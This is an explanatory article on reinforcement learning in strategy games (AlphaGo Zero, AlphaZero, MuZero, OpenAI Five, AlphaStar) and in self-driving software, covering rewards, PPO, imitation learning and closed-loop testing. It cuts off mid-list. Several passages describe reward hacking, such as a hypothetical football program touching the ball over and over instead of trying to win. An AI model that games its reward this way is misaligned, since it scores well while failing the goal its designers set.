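# Reinforcement learning in strategy games and self-driving cars: training, rewards and safety on the road

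## How reinforcement learning works, and how a road differs from a game board

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, using a number called the reward to tell good results from bad. It has produced programs that play Go, chess and some video games at a superhuman level. Companies and university groups now also use it to train driving software, mostly in simulation, since trial and error on a public road would injure people. In the Princeton doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) describes the central idea as specifying the outcome and leaving the behaviour open. The designer writes a reward function, and training searches for whatever behaviour collects the most reward. That behaviour can be very good, but it can also be strange, because training works on the reward as written, which may not match what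 the designer meant.

### States, actions and rewards

The state is everything about the world at one moment that affects what happens next, and the observation is the part of the state that reaches the program. In Go the two are the same, because the whole position is visible on the board. On a road, the observation can leave out part of the state, such as a cyclist hidden from the car's cameras by a parked van. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, points out that when this happens, a program that reacts only to its latest observation will do worse than it could. The usual remedy is to give the program some form of memory, such as the last few camera frames.

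An action is something the program can do at one step, such as placing a stone or turning the steering wheel by some angle. The policy, written π, is the learned rule that picks an action based on what the program observes, and today it is usually a neural network. After each action, the world moves to a new state and the program receives a reward, which is a single number. If the next state depends only on the present state and the action, this setup is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in the field.

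What matters is the reward over time. The return, G, is the sum of the rewards from now on, each multiplied by a power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The E stands for an average over all sources of randomness, including any in the policy. Because the objective is an average, a rare disaster counts only as its probability times its penalty.

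The discount factor makes a reward worth less the later it comes. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a quicker route to the same goal scores slightly better. The factor also determines roughly how far ahead rewards influence the policy. With steps of a tenth of a second and γ = 0.95, this horizon is about two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres.

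### A car at a junction

Suppose a car is at a stop line. Each step lasts one second, and the car can wait or go. Crossing safely gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Each second of waiting gives a reward of −1. A collision gives a reward of −1,000 and also ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. These numbers are invented, but real driving rewards have terms of this kind. A van is approaching, and going now carries a 2 per cent risk of a collision. One second later the van will have passed and the way will be clear.

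- Go now: 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2
- Wait, then go: −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8

The best policy is therefore to wait. If the collision penalty is cut to 50, going is worth 9.8 − 1 = 8.8, more than the 8 for waiting, so the best policy is to go, with a one-in-fifty chance of a crash, to save a second. The two choices are worth the same at a penalty of 90. If the penalty stays at 50 but the discount factor rises to 0.99, waiting is worth 8.9 and is again the better choice.

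The car can also end up too cautious. If the penalty is again 1,000 and the discount factor 0.9, but the traffic never thins out, going carries the same 2 per cent risk every second. Waiting for ever has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − …, which adds up to −10. This is slightly better than the −10.2 for going, so the car never leaves the line. In all these cases, the training algorithm has correctly maximised the return that the designer defined.

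A second difficulty is that rewards may come too rarely. If the only reward is for winning a long game or reaching a distant address, a program will almost never earn it early in training. Reward shaping adds rewards for behaviour that looks helpful to the reward for the desired outcome. Some forms of it provably leave the best policy unchanged, but many do not. Murphy imagines a football-playing program that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. That would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written in a way its designers did not want.

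### How training finds a policy

Most of the systems relevant here train a second network beside the policy. This value network predicts the return from a situation. If the policy waits at the stop line for the van to pass and then goes, the correct prediction is 8. The outcome of a game or a drive may come hundreds of steps after the action that decided it, but the value network gives an estimate immediately. That estimate also serves as a baseline for judging actions. An action's advantage is the return it leads to minus the predicted return from the situation. Pulling out in front of the van leads to a return of −10.2, so its advantage is −10.2 − 8 = −18.2. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely.

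How much more or less likely, in one go, turns out to matter a good deal. The advantages come from a limited batch of experience, and they are a poor guide to a policy very different from the one that gathered it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated updates on the same batch often wreck the policy. Their algorithm, PPO, improves a policy in small, limited steps. Many copies of the current policy gather experience in parallel, the value network helps to turn that experience into advantages, and several rounds of adjustment follow before the next batch. For each action PPO computes the ratio r of its new probability to its old one, and maximises the average of

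min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the advantage, ε is typically 0.2, and "clip" holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. Say the old policy went at the junction half the time, and going had a negative advantage. The update lowers the probability of going, but below 0.4 (a ratio of 0.8) any further cut gains nothing from that batch. The limit is a soft one: it takes away the incentive for a larger change without forbidding it. Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit at all the average was −0.39, worse than random, because of a very bad result on one of the tasks.

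The program also needs opponents to play against or other road users to drive among. In self-play, copies of the learning policy fill these roles, so the opposition improves at the same pace as the policy, and every game supplies experience from each side of the board. Self-play needs no human opponents or records of human play. In simulated traffic, the copies can learn to merge and give way to one another, though they may settle on habits that human drivers do not share.

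### Imitation, and why small errors grow

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy human actions from very large collections of recorded driving, without a reward function. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that current driving networks mostly start this way, and that reinforcement learning is one of several methods developers then use to refine them.

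A driving policy trained purely by imitation learns from recordings that show only situations the human driver got into. If it drifts a little towards the kerb, it reaches a position that the human never occupied, has no example to follow, and is likely to err again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the worst case in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a policy errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε. With one error in a thousand and 100 steps, it could make 10 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if errors did not lead to further errors.

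In their experiment with a racing game, a policy trained on a human's laps kept driving the kart off the track. More laps did not help, because they were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. So they let the policy drive, had the human supply the correct steering for the situations it got into, and retrained it on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds of this procedure, which they named DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track.

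Researchers dispute whether errors must grow this fast. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that training on recordings alone can limit error growth to be proportional to T under four conditions: the training loss is suitable, a single policy is used at every step, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the network can represent that expert exactly. A human driver hardly meets the third condition. Steering is also a continuous quantity, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors in such tasks can grow exponentially with the length of the task, which is worse than the quadratic bound, even when expert and copy are both simple. Sufficiently varied expert data avoids this. How badly a particular car will drift cannot be determined from these results and has to be measured in tests.

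### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Such a test can be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the policy receives a recorded moment and produces a plan, which has no effect on what comes next. In closed-loop simulation, the policy's actions change what happens next, so if the car drifts towards the kerb, the next camera view is from nearer the kerb. Some simulators are only partly closed-loop. In *DriveE2E* (2025), for example, the camera views follow the simulated car, but the other vehicles replay their recorded paths, so a car behind will not brake in response to the simulated car braking.

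Driving networks can do well on one test and badly on another. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading networks only on turns at junctions. Developers mostly compare such networks on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans made from recorded situations. Four of the models planned 86 to 95 per cent of turns successfully on it. Six models then had to drive turns themselves in simulators reconstructed from real recordings, and they passed 36 per cent on average, even under a more lenient rule. In most failures the car left the road or ran into something beside it, and few involved hitting another vehicle.

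Rotating a car by only four degrees as it entered the junction made it fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed. DAgger helped here as well. Gao and colleagues started with a lane-keeping network that passed 19 per cent of turns in one simulator. Training on recordings raised this to 51 per cent, and adding training on its own driving raised it to 76 per cent. They also deliberately pushed the car off its line and trained the network on its recovery. The network learned to correct most of those pushes but did no better on the turns it drove unaided, presumably because the errors a policy makes by itself differ from the ones engineers think to introduce.

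Open-loop scores are still somewhat informative. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work by Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fell as networks of one family grew larger, although the relationship did not hold across different designs. Open-loop tests can also underrate a good plan. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they often penalise a valid alternative, such as waiting where the recorded human went.

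Compounding errors are one case of a wider problem called distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy meets in training and those it meets in use. In that case the policy's own errors cause the shift, but snow, roadworks, a city with different driving habits or even a change of simulator can also cause one. In the turning tests, five models passed an average of 64 per cent of turns in the simulator that their developers had used for training or testing, and 36 per cent in the other two. The shift from any simulator to a real street is presumably larger. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that used CARLA, a popular simulator, and lists that shift among the persistent problems, along with rare rewards and the lack of safety guarantees.

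### Inside a self-driving car, and who is responsible in it

A self-driving system traditionally works in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) sense the surroundings, and software turns their readings into a picture of lanes, vehicles and people. A prediction stage estimates where the vehicles and people will be over the next few seconds. A planning stage picks a path and a speed. A control stage then converts the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. The "end-to-end" networks in the turning tests merge most of these stages into one model that turns camera images into a planned path. Reinforcement learning can train the planning stage alone or refine the merged network.

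How much a failure matters depends on whether a human is supposed to catch it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the car can steer or control its speed, and at Level 2 it can do both, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver and must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the system drives under limited conditions, and the person must take over on request. At Level 4 nobody in the car has to drive or take over. The system handles everything within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions it is designed for, and it must bring the car to a safe state by itself if something goes wrong. A Waymo robotaxi with an empty driver's seat is at Level 4. A Level 5 car would be able to drive itself without limits on where and when, but no such car exists.

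A Level 2 system and a Level 4 system may run similar networks and make similar errors, but the Level 2 system has a human driver as a backup, though people are not good at paying attention when they have nothing to do. The Level 4 system needs evidence that it is safe without a backup, which is hard to gather by the methods that worked for games. A Go program can play millions of complete games against itself in a simulator that reproduces the game exactly. Driving simulators only approximate real streets, yet *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) observes that safety confines closed-loop evaluation of driving to simulation.

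| | Strategy games | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Complete, fixed and known to the programmer | Traffic law, plus local custom, and people who break both |
| Restarts | Free and unlimited | Free in simulation only |
| Score | A win or a loss | No agreed single number; safety, progress and comfort conflict |
| Other players | Mostly opponents, who gain when the program loses | Mostly partners with their own destinations, who also want to avoid a crash |
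| Cost of an error | A lost game | Possibly a death |
| Simulator | Exact, because it is the game itself | Approximate in its physics, its sensor images and above all its people |

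## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: learning from wins and losses alone

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its training had begun with imitation learning, in which one network learned to predict the moves of human experts. Reinforcement learning then refined that network. In October 2017 DeepMind published a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how it started from random moves and learned from a single reward per game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After three days of training, it won all 100 games it played against the version that had beaten Lee.

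### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero combines the policy and value networks into one network with two outputs. Its input is the current board and the last few positions. The earlier positions matter because Go forbids repeating one, so the current board does not fully determine which moves are legal. The outputs are a probability p for each move and a value v between −1 and 1, which predicts the result for the player whose turn it is.

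The network on its own plays quickly but makes many mistakes, so the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search before each move. The search simulates continuations using the rules of Go, and uses the network to choose which ones to try and to evaluate the positions they lead to. In training, the program ran 1,600 of these simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then counted how often the search had gone through each available move and converted the counts into probabilities. These probabilities are written π (which here no longer stands for the policy) and are usually a much better guide than p.

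Training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself, searching before every move and choosing moves according to π.
2. The rules settle who won. The program stores every position of the game with its search probabilities π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 otherwise.
3. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π, and v closer to z.
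4. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

The loop works because the search chooses better moves than the network that guides it. The network learns to predict, without searching, the moves that the search found with 1,600 simulations, and the next search then starts from better predictions. Silver and colleagues measured how much the search still added at the end of a longer training run. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network alone rated 3,055, slightly below the first published AlphaGo, and with search it rated 5,185.

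### One search, with numbers

Each simulation starts from the current position and works down a tree of possible moves. At every position s on the way, it takes the move a with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c_puct × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

- N(s, a) is the number of earlier simulations that took move a from s, and Σ_b N(s, b) is the total over all the moves b available there.
- P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move.
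- Q(s, a) is the average of the values found beyond that move, or 0 if no simulation has tried it.
- c_puct is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets.

The second part of the score is large for a move that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search visits the move more often, so in a long search Q determines the choice. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The search then passes the resulting v back along the path, updating N and Q for every move. The sign of v changes at each step because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

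In an invented position with three legal moves, A, B and C, the network gives the moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c_puct is 1. The last column below gives the value of the new position each simulation reached, from the point of view of the player choosing between A, B and C.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | −0.2 |
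| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | B | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.17 | B | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | B | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.22 | A | −0.4 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.24 | B | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.26 | B | 0.2 |

The scores tie at first, and in this example the search breaks the tie by choosing the move with the highest probability, which is A. A leads to a slightly bad position, so the second simulation tries B, which looks good. The third takes B again and continues to the opponent's reply. The estimate there is only 0.2, so Q for B falls to 0.3, the average of 0.4 and 0.2. By the sixth simulation, the exploration part of A's score has grown enough for the search to try A again, with a worse result than before. C gets no visits in this short search but soon would in a longer one.

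The visit counts are now 2, 6 and 0, which makes π 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The network preferred A and the search prefers B, and the network now trains on that correction. It does so by reducing a single number, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

None of the formula's three terms is specific to Go. The first is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network gave the position a value of 0.1 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second term measures how far the network's probabilities are from the search's. Here it is 1.03, and it would fall to 0.56 if p matched π exactly. In the third term, θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, and ‖θ‖² for the sum of their squares. The small constant c, set to 0.0001, keeps those numbers from growing large, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

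### Why the result of the game is enough

The car at the stop line needed one reward value for waiting and another for crashing, and changing either could change the best policy. Go requires almost no such choices because the whole aim is to win under the rules. A reward for winning is therefore correct by definition, and a program that earns it in a strange way has still won. The reward can ignore the margin, since a win by half a point counts as much as a win by a large margin.

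DeepMind still had to make a few decisions about the reward, each a small departure from the real game. Human scoring in Go assumes that the players have settled their boundaries before they stop, which programs may not do, so DeepMind used the stricter Tromp-Taylor rules in training and kept the usual Chinese rules for matches. In chess, its later program AlphaZero counted very long training games as draws.

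A single reward at the end of a game of some 250 moves would normally be too rare to learn from. Self-play removes much of that difficulty. Both players are the same program, so one of them wins every game, even when both are still moving at random, whereas a beginner who only played a champion would see only losses. The search removes the rest of the difficulty by producing a separate target π for every move, in addition to the game's single result.

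All this depends on the kind of game. Silver and colleagues call their method most directly applicable to "zero-sum games of perfect information". With perfect information, the search starts from a known position. In poker, it would have to start from a guess about the other player's cards. In the video games played by OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, where much of the map is hidden, training also needed extra rewards or varied opponents.

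The program was also given the exact rules, which it used to generate every position in the search, recognise the end of a game and score it. The search therefore always produced the correct position after a move, although its evaluation of that position could be wrong.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single value describes a position for both players. A program can reasonably plan for the most damaging reply, because its opponent is looking for that reply too. A car that planned this way would assume that other drivers were trying to hit it. Even in Go, a copy of the program only approximates the most dangerous opponent. Weak opponents have since beaten KataGo, a superhuman program trained in a similar way, by steering it into positions that it misjudges.

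### What three days of training took

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days. After 36 hours, it overtook the version that had beaten Lee. The 100-game match took place after 72 hours, with the same time limits as the match in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the older program used 48.

Four chips were enough to play a match, but training required far more. An outside analysis, also titled *AlphaGo Zero*, estimates the number from the published figures. Five million games of 250 moves, at 0.4 seconds per move, come to 500 million seconds, or about 6,000 days of computing. To finish in three days, DeepMind would have needed about 2,000 TPUs running in parallel.

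Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games to see what those games would have contributed. This network correctly predicted 54 per cent of professionals' moves, against 49 per cent for AlphaGo Zero, but it played worse, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later dropped some of them for its own variants. It was slow to learn ladders, long chases across the board that human players learn about very early.

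A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days, producing a program that beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master used nearly the same method but had started from human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

### AlphaZero, and the argument over its matches

These results did not show whether the design would work for games other than Go. AlphaGo Zero had, for instance, used the symmetry of the Go board to turn each position into eight training examples. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, did not use this symmetry, and it added a result of 0 for draws. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go separately, with the same type of network and almost the same settings. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong.

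AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. Newspapers emphasized the short training time, but 5,000 TPUs were generating games during those hours. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to generate as many.

AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in its first match against Stockfish. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave each program one minute per move and gave Stockfish one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected to both conditions. He said that Stockfish's programmers had worked hard to make it spend extra time on critical moves, which it couldn't do with a fixed minute per move, and that the memory was far too small for the number of processors. The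 version of Stockfish was also a year old. Others complained that it had no library of openings, and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that it ran on much weaker hardware than AlphaZero.

DeepMind answered most of this a year later. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report a 1,000-game match against Stockfish. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the kind of processors used in the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main tournament for chess programs. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won shorter matches against the newest development version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening library. In shogi it won 91 per cent of its games against Elmo, the reigning computer champion, and in Go it won 61 per cent against AlphaGo Zero.

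The hardware complaint is harder to settle, because Stockfish could not use TPUs and there is no obviously fair way to compare the two kinds of chip. The best evidence is a handicap match in which AlphaZero had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and still won. In that match it examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did, so its advantage came mostly from choosing and judging positions well. That advantage is easy to overstate, though, because 155 wins and 6 losses in the 1,000-game match give a score of 57 per cent when draws count as half a point.

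### MuZero: learning the rules as well

AlphaZero still needed the rules of each game for its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with a learned model. In their program, MuZero, one network turns observations into an internal state, and a second predicts how each possible action would change that state. The internal state only has to yield good predictions of the reward, the value and the best move, so it need not resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a record on 57 Atari video games. On Atari, however, longer searches helped much less than in Go, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there. MuZero still had to learn from the real games, and its Atari training used 20 billion frames, roughly ten years of continuous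 play. With a learned model, programmers don't have to write the rules down, but a car would still need to get that experience from a simulator or the road.

### Chess programs in 2025 and 2026

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers rebuilt its method as Leela Chess Zero, which for years was Stockfish's main rival. Stockfish has since pulled ahead. It won the TCEC final of September 2025 with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws, according to the blog post *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Its score of 57.5 per cent was almost exactly what AlphaZero scored against Stockfish in 2018. The comparison is loose, since TCEC makes the programs start from set openings, many of which favour one side.

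Stockfish, which AlphaZero had beaten, now also uses a neural network to evaluate positions, though a small one, in place of handwritten formulas. It keeps its traditional search, which covers far more positions than AlphaZero's. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival program Komodo, predicted in 2018 that the strongest engine would be a hybrid of this kind.

In the 2026 final, Stockfish beat a newer program, Reckless, 59 to 41. This was Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela did not reach that final, although a poster in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) pointed out that it had scored 50 per cent against Stockfish in their few games in the qualifying division. Stockfish (2026) released version 19 in September and measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18.

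## OpenAI Five and AlphaStar: extra rewards and varied opponents

Large video games lack most of the conditions that let AlphaZero learn from wins and losses alone. Most of the map is hidden, the players act at the same time, and a win may come after tens of thousands of actions. In 2019 two programs reached the top levels of such games without searching ahead. OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the highest league of StarCraft II. OpenAI dealt with the long wait for a result mainly by adding rewards during the game. DeepMind started from human games and trained its program against a varied set of opponents. Programs from 2025 and 2026 have needed these methods much less, though in smaller games.

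### The reward table of OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, which gets stronger as it collects gold and experience. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Each team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy that acts 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. At a typical step, it chooses from between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions. The policy is a neural network, and a separate copy controls each of the team's five heroes. Each copy has a memory of earlier steps.

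Even when a team of beginners wins, the result gives little indication of which of its 20,000 actions helped. OpenAI therefore used reward shaping. Team members who knew the game chose the rewards at the start of the project and changed them little afterwards. These are the main ones:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
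| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero who gains it |
| Losing all health | −2 | The hero who loses it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |
| Being in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 per second | The hero concerned |

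The −0.6 reward for a kill only partly offsets the reward for the large amount of gold and experience that the kill brings. The reward for health is nonlinear. Falling from full health to half lowers the reward by 0.56, and losing the other half lowers it by 1.44.

OpenAI then adjusted these numbers in three ways. From each hero's reward it subtracted the average reward of the five enemies, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss. Without this step, both teams could in principle score well by collecting gold in peace. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, because heroes become so powerful that late events would otherwise swamp early ones. The last adjustment is a parameter called team spirit, τ, which mixes a hero's own reward ρᵢ with the team's average ρ̄:

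rᵢ = (1 − τ) × ρᵢ + τ × ρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five share the rewards equally. OpenAI started training with τ at 0.3, because a low value gives each hero a clearer signal about its own actions, and gradually raised it to 1, because the aim is for the team to win.

### One fight, with numbers

Suppose heroes A and B enter a fight while their three teammates are elsewhere. Everyone starts at full health. A kills two enemy heroes and ends the fight at half health, while B draws the enemy's attacks and dies. Each kill earns the killer 300 gold and 400 experience points (invented amounts).

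- A: 600 × 0.006 + 800 × 0.002 − 2 × 0.6 − 0.56 = 3.44
- B: −2 − 1 = −3
- The enemy who killed B: 300 × 0.006 + 400 × 0.002 − 0.6 = 2
- Each of the two dead enemies: −2 − 1 = −3

The other two enemies get nothing, so the enemy average is (2 − 3 − 3) / 5 = −0.8. Subtracting this average adds 0.8 to the reward of every hero on A's team.

| Hero | Own reward | After subtracting the enemy average (τ = 0) | τ = 0.3 | τ = 1 |
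|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.44 | 4.24 | 3.23 | 0.89 |
| B | −3.00 | −2.20 | −1.27 | 0.89 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The team has lost one hero and killed two. With no team spirit, B would still learn to avoid such fights, while at τ = 1 it would be rewarded for its sacrifice. For a fight 20 minutes into the game, the time adjustment multiplies all these figures by 0.36, leaving 0.32 per hero.

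The discount factor, γ, determines how the reward from the fight compares with the reward for winning. OpenAI expressed it as a horizon, the length of a step divided by 1 − γ, and lengthened the horizon from 60 seconds to 840 during training. A win ten minutes away adds about 0.18 to the return at a horizon of 180 seconds, which is less than the fight adds, and about 2.4 at 840 seconds. A trained policy won more games when Berner and colleagues continued its training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes.

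### What the extra rewards did to play

Training maximised this sum, which is only a stand-in for the chance of winning. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a study of a simpler strategy game with a similar reward, notes that under both rewards a program can sometimes score more through other good behaviour than by winning. OpenAI found a sign of this by accident when a team member, while debugging, set 128 leftover numbers in the network to zero and the altered version won about 55 per cent of its games against the original. Its shaped reward was about the same, which is probably why training had never found the improvement.

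Earlier in the project, all five heroes tended to move together along one route and fight whoever came. This worked well in the short term but gave up the resources on the rest of the map. OpenAI responded by adding the penalty for being in the wrong area, but it made little difference in a later test.

The extra rewards may not have been necessary. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded only the result of the game and set the horizon to an hour. The policy learned more slowly but eventually beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached 155 on a skill scale where the hand-written program scored about 100 and the version that played the world champions scored 254. The extra rewards therefore greatly reduced the computing needed to reach the lower skill levels. The experiment doesn't show whether a policy could reach the top level without them.

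### The world champions and the public

OpenAI trained the policy with PPO between June 2018 and April 2019. The policy played against its current version in 80 per cent of games and against older versions in the rest. Up to 1,536 graphics processors computed the updates. Once the design was final, OpenAI trained a second policy from scratch. Training took two months and a fifth of the computing, and the second policy beat the first in over 98 per cent of games.

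OpenAI Five played a slightly restricted version of the game that professionals play. This version supported 17 of the 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units. Hand-written scripts bought OpenAI Five's equipment and chose which abilities to improve. OpenAI Five read the state of the game as data, so it saw everything visible to its team at once, whereas a human has to click around the map. Its average reaction time of 217 milliseconds was close to a human's.

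In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost both its games against professionals at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Days later OpenAI opened it to the public for a long weekend, and it won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4 per cent. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play had properly begun. Excluding all 3,140, its win rate was 99.0 per cent.

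Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five. VICE reported that the first was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and that players were learning to exploit the system's weaknesses as the games went on. One team won ten times. According to Joyletto's *OpenAI’s bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2*, those wins came in a row and by the same method, split-pushing, which means attacking buildings in several places at once instead of meeting the other team in a fight. This probably took away much of OpenAI Five's advantage, because it relied heavily on large group fights.

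Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said nobody had found "easy-to-execute exploits" in OpenAI Five like those in hand-written programs, PCGamesInsider.biz reported. His claim is fair if OpenAI Five is compared with OpenAI's one-on-one program of 2017. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes how players beat that earlier program by getting dozens of computer-controlled soldiers to chase them around the map until its tower fell. Still, one team needed only a few days to find a method that worked against OpenAI Five ten times in a row, and the program could not adapt because it was no longer learning.

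### AlphaStar's start from human games

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate that there are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Their reward for the game itself was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount.

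The difficulty was finding new strategies. Suppose a policy has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft for the first time, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training steers it back to ground units. It would have to get thousands of steps right by chance before aircraft paid off. DeepMind used human games in three ways to get round this:

1. Imitation learning on 971,000 recorded games by the top 22 per cent of players produced a starting policy. This policy alone was better than 84 per cent of ranked players.
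2. During reinforcement learning, a penalty grew as the policy's action probabilities moved away from those of the starting policy. The measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.
3. In some games the policy also received a reward for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order of the first 20 units and buildings.

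Vinyals and colleagues tested these in smaller training runs, on an Elo scale where a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's easiest built-in opponent scores 418. Without human data, the policy reached only 149. Imitation alone gave 936, and reinforcement learning from that start raised the score to 1,020. Adding the penalty raised it to 1,400, and adding the human strategies as well raised it to 1,540. A good starting point was therefore not enough, presumably because the policy soon dropped human strategies that it had not yet learned to use well. Researchers later applied similar penalties to the board game Diplomacy and to driving, in an approach called human-regularised self-play.

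### Why self-play can go in circles

Suppose a policy learns rock-paper-scissors by playing against a copy of itself, and at first it always plays rock. Training shifts it to paper, which beats rock, and then to scissors, which beats paper. Each version beats the one before it, but after three rounds the policy is back to playing rock. StarCraft has similar loops. An early attack beats a player who puts everything into the economy, a strong defence beats the early attack, and a player who focuses on the economy outgrows one who builds too much defence.

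One remedy is to train against all past versions. If those have played rock, paper and scissors equally often, no single choice beats the mixture, so there is nothing to chase. But most old versions are weak, and games against them teach little. AlphaStar therefore met old opponents with a probability proportional to

(1 − w)ᵖ

where w is its win rate against that opponent and p sets how strongly to favour the hard ones. With p = 2 and three opponents that it beats 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. It would play 71 per cent of these games against the opponent that usually beats it, and 1 per cent against the one it usually beats.

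DeepMind also trained policies whose only job was to find weaknesses. The whole collection, which it called the league, had three kinds of agent (the usual word for a policy together with its training):

- Main agents, one for each of the game's three races, were the ones DeepMind meant to use. They spent about a third of their games on self-play and most of the rest on past members of the league.
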